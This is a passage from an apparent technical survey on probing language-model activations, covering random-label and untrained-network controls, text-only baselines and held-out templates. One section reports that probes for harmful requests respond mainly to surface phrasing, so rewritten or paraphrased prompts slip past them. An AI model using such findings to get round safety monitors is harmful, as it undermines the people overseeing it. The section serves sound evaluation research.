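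Accuracy also differed between relations more than a single average suggests. With the training sentences, accuracy at the best layer was 98 percent for opposites and 74 percent for synonyms. A second test swapped the two words and reversed the correct label, so that a "more specific" pair became a "more general" one. Accuracy fell from 88 to 81 percent for pairs that began as "more general", but from 89 to 65 percent for those that began as "more specific". The probe for "more specific" seems to have relied partly on something other than the direction of the relation. A study of only opposites and synonyms could not have found this, because those relations have no direction.

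Valer and colleagues varied the question instead. They gave a linear probe only the activation of a sentence and trained it to predict how the model would answer a question about that sentence. When the question was whether a statement is true, they offered the model three pairs of answers: "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", and "Yes" and "No". In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections, was 0.94, 0.93 and 0.93 for the three pairs. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B it was between 0.90 and 0.92, but it varied more in the early layers.

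For the question of which language a sentence is in, they translated the instructions. Llama scored 0.98 with English instructions and 0.90 with Italian ones, while Gemma's score fell from 0.62 to 0.51. They used a separate probe for each wording because the allowed answers were different words. The results therefore show that the answers stay linearly decodable when the question changes, but they don't show that one direction works for every wording. Diera and Scherp's test is stricter on this point because it kept the probes fixed.

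Neither study tests whether a linear map can get from a person to their father. The relations in both studies have between two and twenty possible answers, so the results can't show why linear maps do so badly on relations with hundreds of answers.

### A property of the relation or of the subject?

On the first reading, linearity depends on the relation. The model gets from a country to its capital in a roughly linear way, but uses a more complicated method to get from a company to its CEO. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible names is too large to encode linearly at a single layer. On the second reading, which Rohweder and colleagues favour, linearity depends on what the model already associates with the subject. It associates "France" with Paris before it is asked about capitals, but doesn't associate most people's names with their fathers.

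The strongest evidence for the first reading comes from invented subjects, which can't evoke their answers. Lu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the entity lens, asked four models about 200 such subjects for each of 15 relations. When asked which constellation the made-up star Bolo-03459 belongs to, one model answered "Scorpius". The more linear a relation was for real subjects, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Something about the relation or its set of plausible answers therefore matters even when the subject is unknown, but the study could not fully separate a relation's linearity from how few plausible answers it has.

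The linguistic relations also fit the first reading better. In GPT-J, the map from an adjective to its superlative was about 93 percent faithful. Rohweder and colleagues left such relations out because "tall is known for" makes no sense, so their result covers only people, places, companies and other named things.

The correlation of 0.7355 and some evidence from individual countries support the second reading. In a follow-up experiment, Rohweder and colleagues used 22 countries for which the model correctly gave both the capital and the largest city. The capital map was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 added countries, which are mentioned less often in text. Both groups were tested on the same relation, so the difference must come from the countries or their answers.

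Within single relations, however, the lens poorly predicts how well the map does. If linearity depends on what each subject evokes, the map should do better on subjects for which the lens ranks the answer higher. The correlation between the two rankings had a median of 0.235 and was negative for some relations. Rohweder and colleagues blame faults in the dataset, including ambiguous names and first tokens like "University". They may be right, but until someone repeats the test on cleaner data, the second reading has better support across relations than across facts within a relation.

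The two readings may each describe a different part of the map. The formula adds a constant to a term that depends on the subject. For the 22 countries, Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant from the capital map with the subject term from the largest-city map. This gave 12 capitals, as many as the original map, while the constant alone gave none. This suggests that the constant specifies the question and the subject term supplies associations for answering it. The separation isn't complete, because substituting the subject term from a currency map gave only 6 capitals.

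A relation may also have low faithfulness because the method missed a linear encoding, although both readings assume the model has none. Valer and colleagues fitted linear relational embeddings to their four questions and came close to their trained probe's results only for truth. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear readouts on subject activations for facts from Wikipedia. The readouts ranked the right object first for 53 to 55 percent of facts in three models, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the most common object. These averages are a reason to try a trained readout before calling a relation non-linear, though they don't show that fathers and CEOs are linearly decodable.

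### Relations that would separate the two readings

A good test needs two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer. The father and mother relations meet both requirements for 748 people in the dataset, but the map for each relation is only 7 percent faithful, which is too low for a useful comparison.

Capitals and largest cities are more promising. A researcher could let the model write freely about each country and record whether it mentions the capital or the largest city more readily, then group the countries by the result. The model would probably mention Istanbul more readily than Ankara for Turkey, and might mention New Delhi more readily than Mumbai for India. If linearity is a property of the relation itself, the linear map for capitals should do about equally well in both groups. If it depends on which city the model associates more strongly with the country,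 the capital map should do better for countries like India and the largest-city map for countries like Turkey. The lists would need more than 22 countries, and the countries in the two groups would have to be equally well known.

The large answer sets need a separate test. Some people are known largely for a parent, as Julian Lennon is for John Lennon, and some companies for their CEO, as Tesla is for Elon Musk. Fitting and testing a map on hundreds of such cases would keep the relation and the large set of names but use answers that are easy to evoke. High faithfulness would favour the second reading, and continued failure would favour the first.

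The reverse case is a relation with few possible answers, where the subject seldom suggests the correct one, such as the home country of a building's architect. The answer for the Sydney Opera House is Denmark, although the name suggests Australia. If a map recovered many such answers, that would count against the second reading, provided the map clearly beat a constant guess and also beat a map that always gives the country where the building stands.

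In all these tests, the answers should begin with different tokens, and the model needs to have learned both the answers and which subject each name refers to. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, for example, but the lens's top token for him was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing.

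## Random labels, untrained networks and text-only baselines

A map from people to their universities that scores 59 percent is much less impressive when always answering "University" scores the same. Three stronger baselines apply to probes. Training a probe on random labels measures how much of its score could come from memorising words. Training one on the activations of an untrained network measures the score that the network's design gives without any learning. A text-only classifier measures how well the words predict the label without the model.

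### Random labels

The simplest random-label control gives each example its own random label, so a probe scores at chance on the test set. This helps check that the test procedure is sound, but it doesn't measure how well a probe can label new sentences using memorised words.

Hewitt and Liang therefore assigned the random labels to words. For their part-of-speech control task, they drew one of the 45 tags for each word in the vocabulary, roughly matching how common each tag is in real text, and used that tag in every sentence. If "dog" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, it kept that tag everywhere. A probe can predict such tags in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. They define selectivity as a difference between two accuracies:

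$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Suppose a researcher uses the 400 "[name] is [trait]." sentences to probe whether a trait is a compliment. For the control, they label each of the 20 traits by coin toss, so "tall" might count as a compliment in every sentence and "kind" as an insult. The probe scores 100 percent on the real labels, but it also scores about 100 percent on the random ones, because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can divide 20 words in almost any way. Selectivity is about 0, so the result gives no reason to think that the activations group compliments together. If the researcher instead tests on traits absent from training, the probe can only score about 50 percent on the random labels. A score of 90 percent on the real labels would then give a selectivity of about 40 points.

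Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo show how much the choice of probe matters:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Dropout, a common way to limit memorising by switching off random parts of the probe during training, didn't help. A harder task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the random version, a random rule attached each word to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. The hidden-layer probe scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on the random one, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence that ELMo represents sentence structure.

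### Whether memorising is a fault

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language includes knowing thousands of separate words. They also consider the control task unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one random tag, so the best possible solution to the task is a lookup table with no trained weights.

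Their main argument treats probing as a measurement of information. Let $H(T)$ be the uncertainty about a label $T$, and $H(T \mid R)$ the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation $R$. The information that the activation carries about the label is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody can compute the last term exactly, but a probe's average penalty on new data gives an estimate that is, on average, too high. A probe therefore gives a lower limit on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

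Activations computed from a sentence can't carry more information about the label than the sentence does, and if no two sentences produce identical activations, the activations carry exactly as much. A perfect probe would then measure a property of language, not of the model, and would give the same result for almost any network, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave the definition of "easily" to later work.

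One study compared the language model BERT with fastText word embeddings, which ignore context. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits without any input, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT. Context therefore reduced the uncertainty by a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the original 3.61. BERT beat fastText on this task in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical relations, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12 percent.

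Whether memorising matters depends on the claim. Recognising the word "dog" is most of what it takes to know that it is a noun, so memorising does little to undermine the claim that activations carry that fact. But a probe that memorised four sentences about a character could predict the character's calmness even if the model had not inferred it. The matching control for the slot study would give each description text a random trait and keep that trait wherever the text occurs. If a probe predicted the random traits as well as the real ones, its accuracy would be no evidence that the slots hold traits.

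### Random labels depend on the model too

If random labels measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the same probe should score about the same on any activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values:

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
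| Trained | Hidden layer | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| Untrained | Linear | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |
| Untrained | Hidden layer | 47.89% | 45.71% | 2.18 |

On random tags, the linear probe scored 13 points higher with the trained model's activations than with the untrained model's, and the hidden-layer probe scored 24 points higher. Training seems to make words easier to tell apart, which helps a probe with any task based on words, even one with random labels. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

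Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), so a researcher who ranked the layers by accuracy alone would prefer the first. But the probe was also more accurate on random tags on the first layer (71.2 versus 65.2 percent), so the second layer had the higher selectivity, which is the difference between the two accuracies. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, and that the probe used this to predict the tags.

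Li and colleagues also tried a method with no separate classifier. They trained a short series of vectors to place in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself, with its weights fixed, would output the tag. On the trained model, this method scored 94.28 percent on real tags and 74.48 percent on random ones, the lowest selectivity of the three methods. On the untrained model, it scored 13.14 percent, barely above the 12.58 percent from always choosing the most common tag. The method therefore looks the most prone to memorising when tested with random labels, but the least able to learn the task by itself when tested on the untrained network. A study's ranking of the methods could depend on which of these controls it reported.

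### What survives in an untrained network

An untrained network's activations still carry a good deal of information about the input. Each word starts with its own random vector, and random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe can easily tell them apart. Each layer adds to the word's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector remains part of the sum at every layer. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position in the text, and a probe can decode position in the same way.

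An untrained network also carries information from earlier words to later positions. Its attention tends to spread fairly evenly over the preceding tokens, so the activation at the full stop of "Alice is tall." contains something like an average of the vectors for the words before it, after a fixed random transformation. A linear probe can learn to read "tall" from this, so a probe on an untrained network would probably also score close to 100 percent on the 400 trait sentences.

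An average retains little information about how the words were combined. In "Alice is tall. Bob is funny.", a probe on an untrained network could decode that someone is tall, but could not reliably decode who. The untrained baseline is therefore high for properties that depend on single words and lower for those that depend on how words combine.

Researchers must also choose which weights to randomise. Li and colleagues reset all of them, and their linear probe identified 38.84 percent of the tags. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above, and their linear probe reached 96.3 percent, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer. The two studies differ in other ways, but trained word vectors already contain much of what a tag depends on. Resetting all the weights therefore tests the contribution of training as a whole, while keeping the word vectors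 tests only what the later layers add to them.

Repeated test items can hide the difference between a trained and an untrained network. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets used to probe for grammar and related properties. They found that looking up labels in the training data could classify 97 percent of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset. When they removed the items that lookup could solve, a linear probe's accuracy on a task that divides sentences into phrases fell by 12 percent of its original value with trained BERT and by 25 percent with untrained BERT.

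The untrained network lost more accuracy than the trained one in 11 of the 17 datasets. In four of the other six, lookup could solve few items, so removing those items changed little. Some of the small gaps between trained and untrained networks that critics had cited against probing therefore came from the test sets, where memorization could solve so many items that training the network made little difference.

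### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will match by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of AI models has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible findings even for random networks. It proposes that researchers state a specific alternative to their explanation, build a network or dataset in which that alternative is true, and run the same analysis on it. For a probe, they could train it on $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how many copies match or beat the real model's score:

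$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 copies reaches the model's score, $\hat{p}$ is $1/101$, or about 0.01. If none of 20 does, $\hat{p}$ is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three probing tasks. In predicting the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT comfortably beat random guessing, but none did statistically significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. In predicting parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The third task was predicting the coordinates of places, using the small model Pythia-160M and random copies that kept its trained word vectors. Those vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers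 raised it slightly, and the last trained layers were clearly better than the random copies.

The sentiment result is compatible with BERT having learned something about sentiment. The probes use an average over all the tokens in a sentence. Even in a random network, this average preserves which words occurred, and words like "terrible" are strong clues to sentiment. Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't show that there is none. The paper similarly notes that a layer that doesn't beat the random copies may still carry part-of-speech information, because much of it was already in the word vectors.

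Randomizing all the weights is only one possible comparison. Resetting a single block of layers tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained copy shows whether the structure appears early in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such tests a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. For example, if two labels are perfectly aliased, comparing the model with more random networks won't show which label the probe reads.

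### What the gap shows

If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, training has made the label easier for that probe to read, but the gap doesn't measure how much the network has learned about the property. In Li and colleagues' results, training raised the linear probe's accuracy by 50.7 points on real tags and by 13.0 points on random tags, even though there is nothing to learn about random tags. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves 37.7 points that easier word recognition doesn't explain. This is a rough estimate, because accuracy can't rise above 100 percent and the two tasks start from different baselines.

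A small gap between trained and untrained networks is just as easy to misread. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored only 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained layers, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained ones. The probe on the untrained layers seems to have depended more on recognising individual words, so the similar scores don't show that ELMo learned nothing about parts of speech.

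### Classifiers that see only the text

An untrained network would expose the cue in the invented lying experiment, because a probe can tell "away" from "up" even in random activations. A bag-of-words classifier can find this kind of cue with even less computation. It counts how often each word occurs in a prompt, ignoring word order, and learns one weight per word. It would also score 100 percent on the lying prompts. Other text-only classifiers count adjacent pairs of words or short strings of letters.

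These baselines test the practical version of premise 2, that nothing simple in the prompt predicts the label as well as the activations do. The test is informative only if the classifier is simple, because the argument from information implies that a sufficiently powerful classifier could match any probe using the text alone.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared probes with three text-only baselines. They wanted to know whether a model's activations, before it starts to reply, carry what a user's request will require. They labelled each request with three yes-or-no properties: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as setting an alarm does. An answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right, which guessing achieves 12.5 percent of the time. The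 results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words, with adjacent pairs | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words and strings of letters | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

On the main test, the probe's accuracy is 81.5 points above guessing, but only 10.8 above the bag of words and 8 above the best baseline. The 220 misleading requests contain wording that suggests a wrong label. For example, one mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like live data, but the request already contains the number the user wants. On these requests, the probe's lead over the best baseline grew to 21.8 points, so it uses information that the baselines miss. Its accuracy also fell by more than 33 points, so it probably relies partly on the misleading wording.

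The sentence embeddings are the most useful baseline here. A word-count classifier trained on 1,600 requests has no information that "reserve" and "book" mean similar things, while Llama encodes this from its training text. A probe on Llama could therefore beat word counts just because Llama encodes more about individual words. The embeddings come from E5, another trained network that also encodes word meanings, and they did no better than word counts on the misleading requests.

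A strong text-only score isn't always a sign of a confound. Choo and colleagues used a request's explicit verb to label whether it changes the world, so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user plans to book one. A text-only baseline can do most of that task by reading the verb. The other labels are more worrying, because half the training requests came largely from benchmarks that each supplied a particular class, so a probe could learn to recognize the benchmark's style instead. Devbunova found that format had a similar effect on probes for evaluation awareness. The other half of the requests put all eight classes into each scenario, which weakens the link between style and class, but Choo and colleagues acknowledge that some stylistic shortcuts may remain.

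### Probes for harmful requests

Word counts have been an especially strong baseline in work on detecting harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98 percent of held-out prompts from the same datasets, while simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95 percent.

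The two kinds of classifier could score similarly while using different cues, so Wang and colleagues tested the probes more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt but keep its structure, so that a request for how to make a bomb became one for how to make bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with harmful prompts from AdvBench, classified only 20.6 percent of these rewritten prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o also paraphrased them, it classified 96.0 percent as harmless. The content was harmless both times, so the probe was responding mostly to the prompts' phrasing.

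*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of such probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words. But losing a cue should only lower the AUROC to chance level, about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the probes still separated the two classes but ranked them in reverse, so either another difference between the classes must have remained or the removal must have created one.

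Probes have a larger advantage over word counts when alarming words such as "kill" occur in both harmful and harmless prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person. Each test held out a whole group of prompts along with its alarming words. The best text-only classifier, which counted strings of three to five letters, had an AUROC of 0.728, while probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931.

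Much of this advantage disappeared on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes between 0.669 and 0.840, so the weakest probe led by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the harmful prompts and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

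Even the clear lead on XSTest has more than one explanation. Tsatsos didn't include sentence embeddings among the baselines, and a model that distinguishes processes from people has an advantage over a classifier that counts letters. That distinction does come from the model, but it is about what words mean, and a probe could use it even if the model had no general representation of harm.

### Passing all three controls

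A probe can beat all three baselines and still read a template confound. Suppose a researcher rewrites the lying experiment so that no single word gives the answer away:

- Lie: "The cup is red and the hat is blue. Anna looks from Ben to Carol and tells Ben that the cup is blue and the hat is red."
- Honest report: "The cup is red and the hat is blue. Anna looks from Carol to Ben and tells Ben that the cup is red and the hat is blue."

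In the prompts, liars always look away from the listener, and honest speakers always look towards them. The researcher rotates the names through all three roles and uses new names in the test prompts. Suppose the trained model represents where the speaker is looking, and the probe reads only this, with 97 percent accuracy.

The random-label control gives each speaker's name a random label. The test names are new, so memorising the training names can't help, and the probe scores about 50 percent. Its selectivity is therefore 47 points. A probe on an untrained network should also stay near 50 percent, because random activations contain little information about who looked at whom. The bag-of-words classifier scores exactly 50 percent, because the lie and the honest report contain the same words the same number of times.

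The probe has beaten every baseline by about 47 points without detecting anything about lying. The trained model represents gaze, which depends on how the words combine and accompanies the label in every prompt. To find out whether the probe detects gaze or lying, the researcher needs prompts in which a liar looks at the listener or an honest speaker looks away.

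## Varied templates and held-out patterns

Every baseline missed the gaze cue because all the prompts came from the same two templates. With more templates, a researcher can train the probe on a wider variety, test it on templates excluded from training, or do both. Training on many templates makes it harder for the probe to rely on a cue that appears in only one of them. Testing on new templates shows whether it relies on such cues anyway.

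Suppose the researcher writes eight templates for the lying experiment. Liars look away in one, lower their voices in another and pause before speaking in a third, so each template has its own cue. The researcher pools the prompts and sets aside 20 percent at random for testing. A linear probe with thousands of dimensions can learn eight cues about as easily as one, so it scores 100 percent. On a ninth template, where liars fold their arms, it may score 50 percent. Splitting by prompt doesn't reveal this failure, because the test prompts share templates with the training prompts.

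To avoid the problem, the researcher can train a probe on seven templates, test it on the eighth, and repeat this until each template has been left out once. Choosing a layer requires another set of templates that isn't used in the final test. Otherwise, the best layer's score is inflated, as it was in Diera and Scherp's test.

### What a researcher can hold out

A new template can differ from the old ones in several ways:

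| Held out | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Alice is tall." | "People describe Alice as tall." |
| Layout | One sentence per person | All the names first, then all the traits |
| Position | Alice comes first | Alice comes after three other people |
| Vocabulary | "tall", "funny" | "lanky", "witty" |
| Combinations | Alice is tall, Bob is funny | Alice is funny, Bob is tall |
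| Source dataset | Questions from two benchmarks | Questions from a third |

A probe with one output per trait can't predict a trait that was absent from training. To test it on new vocabulary, the researcher has to use synonyms, counting "lanky" as "tall", or use a broader label such as "compliment". Names are easier to replace, but new names are a weak test of a trait probe because its output is unlikely to depend on the name.

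A split can also hold out combinations of template and filler word while using the same templates in training and test. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studies probes that detect which social group a sentence mentions. Many of its sentences put one of 44 professions into one of five sentence frames, and its splits put all sentences with the same frame and profession in either the training set or the test set. A test sentence therefore never has the same context as a training sentence, but its frame can still appear in training with other professions. The study also repeats part of the experiment with paraphrases, which test the effect of wording more directly.

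Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, varied three of these factors together. The study examines three small language models on binding prompts, in which two people each have a colour, and on syntax prompts about singular and plural nouns. Shu used six templates in two layouts for training, two more templates and a third layout for development, and four further templates and a fourth layout for the final test. The final test covers all eight combinations of familiar or unseen templates, positions and vocabulary.

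The eight cells let a researcher trace the cause of a failure. Suppose a probe scores 95 percent when everything is familiar and 60 percent when the template, vocabulary and position are all new. Those two scores don't show which change caused the drop. If the probe scores 94 percent with only a new template, 93 percent with only new vocabulary and 62 percent with only a new position, the position is responsible. If each change alone lowers accuracy by a point or two, the probe handles any one of them but not all three together.

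An "unseen template" may still closely resemble the templates used in training. Shu's syntax templates share a sentence skeleton and use 12 different relation words, so an unseen template seems to differ only in its relation word. A probe could do well on such templates and still fail on sentences with a different structure.

Shu's other results show that generalisation depends heavily on which parts of the prompts are new. Shu used 128 groups of prompts to estimate a direction in the activations that encoded whether the two people had the same colour or different ones. Shu then checked how much of the same signal this direction captured in 64 groups with new names but the same colours and templates. It captured 85 percent in GPT-2 Small, 80 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 89 percent in Llama-3.2-1B.

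Shu then used a closely related direction to classify pairs as same or different when different words could express the same category. Its accuracy in the three models was 50, 58 and 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance. In the original prompts, two people with the same colour also had the same colour word, so the direction may partly have detected a repeated word. The test with new names couldn't reveal this, because the colour words still repeated.

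### Why more prompts from one template don't help

A probe usually does better on some templates than on others. To generalise beyond the templates in a study, a researcher has to treat them as a sample of the many ways to express the property. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about language experiments in 1973, when researchers checked whether their results would hold for other people but often not for other words and sentences.

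Let $\mu$ be the probe's average accuracy over all suitable templates, $t_i$ the difference between template $i$ and that average, and $e_{ij}$ the remaining variation for prompt $j$. The score on one prompt is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + t_i + e_{ij}$$

If the template differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$ and the prompt differences one of $\sigma$, the average over $T$ templates with $n$ prompts each has the variance

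$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Tn}$$

Prompts from one template all have the same $t_i$, so adding more of them shrinks only the second term. For example, let $\sigma_T$ be 10 percentage points. For a probe that is right about 80 percent of the time, $\sigma$ is about 40 points, because $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then:

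| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.8 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 3.8 points |
| 8 | 1,250 | 10,000 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 4.2 points |

A hundred prompts from 50 templates give a better estimate than 10,000 prompts from one template. Treating the 10,000 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.4 points, which is 25 times too small.

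If the estimated standard deviation between templates, $\sigma_T$, is 10 points, then with eight templates and plenty of prompts the standard error of the average approaches $10/\sqrt{8} \approx 3.5$ points. Because the researcher has to estimate $\sigma_T$ from only those eight templates, a 95 percent confidence interval uses a multiplier of 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96, and extends about 8.4 points either side of the average. Publishing the score for each template lets readers check this calculation.

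The formula assumes that the templates are independent random draws, which is optimistic. When a researcher leaves out one of eight templates at a time, any two of the resulting probes share six of their seven training templates. Researchers also write templates instead of drawing them at random, and eight templates from one person may resemble each other more than eight sentences from different writers. Both problems can make the real error larger than the formula's estimate.

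### Function vectors in eight templates

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested steering across eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals or plurals. For each task and template, Nadaf averaged the last-token activations of prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without them. The difference, called a function vector, should make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf added each vector to the activations for prompts in its own template and in the seven others. Pairing each template with the other seven gives $8 \times 7 = 56$ transfer pairs per task, or 4,032 for all 12 tasks in six models.

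In an earlier study, Nadaf had used the same template wording for different tasks, so an effect of the wording could pass for an effect of the task. In the new study, no two tasks share a template. The antonym templates include "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", while the capital templates include "Which city is the capital of {X}?". The table gives the steering accuracy for five tasks in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

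| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Country's capital | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |

These figures use the best layer and steering strength, which inflates both columns. But most vectors still work on wording they were not built from. Vectors transferred no better between templates in the same style, such as two questions, than between templates in different styles.

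Giving every task its own wording removed one confound but tied each template to its task. Nearly every template names or describes its task, so the prompt already specifies the task without the vector. A vector that encoded only "give the answer straight away, as in the examples" could therefore raise accuracy in all eight templates. The models' accuracy without a vector also correlated with the steering results, at 0.72 to 0.87, which fits this explanation. Adding the antonym vector to prompts about capitals would test it, since a rise in accuracy there would show that the vector isn't specific to antonyms.

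Nadaf also examined whether steering works only where the answer is decodable. The test used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers and needs no training. Decoding counted as successful if, at some layer, the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring ones for more than 10 percent of examples. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10 percent. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both succeeded in 58, only steering in 10, only decoding in 3, and neither in one. (Nadaf also states that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task and model, which the three reversed cases contradict.)

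The ten cases are less paradoxical given that the lens tests whether an answer like "Paris" can be read from activations without the vector, whereas the vector seems to carry the instruction to name a capital. The lens can also miss answers that the model encodes in another form. When the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B had to give a word's first letter, the lens found the answer for 8 percent of examples. A probe with a hidden layer found it for 91 percent, compared with 35 percent when Nadaf shuffled the labels.

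Such probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Three of the other five concern the colours of objects. There are so few common colours that ten guesses usually include the right one, and even probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88 to 99 percent. The test can therefore hardly detect anything in these three cases, so they are weak evidence that the answer is absent.

The variance formula applies to this study too, because the 56 pairs per task reuse only eight wordings. Nadaf reports a correlation of $-0.20$ in one model between the similarity of two vectors and how well they transfer, with a $p$-value of about $10^{-96}$. A correlation that weak would need more than 10,000 independent data points to reach that $p$-value, but each model has only 672 pairs, from 96 templates. The effect size is more informative. After accounting for the task, vector similarity explained at most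 another 1.1 percent of the variation in transfer, so two templates can produce rather different vectors that work equally well.

### From templates to short stories

Probes trained on simple templates sometimes transfer to much freer text. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) trained probes on Tulu-2-13b's activations for templated English texts, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Each text describes two people and gives each a country, an occupation and a favourite food. GPT-3.5-turbo turned the templated texts into stories and then translated them.

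Four linear probes detect which names, countries, occupations and foods a text mentions. A separate measure then matches each attribute to a person by comparing their binding tags, which produces facts such as "Greg is a nurse". To build this measure, Feng and colleagues moved the tags of two people to their midpoint, so that the model could no longer match the people to their attributes. They then calculated which small changes to the activations would restore the correct answers.

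They scored this output by exact match and by the Jaccard index. Exact match is the share of texts for which all six facts are right. The Jaccard index is the number of correct facts divided by the number of distinct facts in the output and the true set combined. If the probes attach one occupation to the wrong person, five of the seven distinct facts are correct, so the Jaccard index is $5/7 \approx 0.71$ and the text is not an exact match.

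| Texts | Probes, Jaccard | Probes, exact match | Model's own answers, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 97% | 100% |
| Stories | 0.90 | 55% | 93% |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 26% | 40% |

Replacing the binding measure with random directions lowered the Jaccard index to about 0.3 for all three kinds of text, so the measure did transfer, even to another language. But the exact-match column shows that the transfer was far from complete, especially for the stories, where the model's own answers were nearly always right.

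Much of the loss comes from errors in detecting the words. On the stories, the four linear probes found all the correct names in 99 percent of texts, foods in 85 percent, countries in 92 percent and occupations in 88 percent. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed on 68 percent of the stories. The remaining, smaller drop to 55 percent would then come from errors in matching attributes to people. The same calculation for Spanish gives 35 percent, and the food probe is the weakest there at 58 percent.

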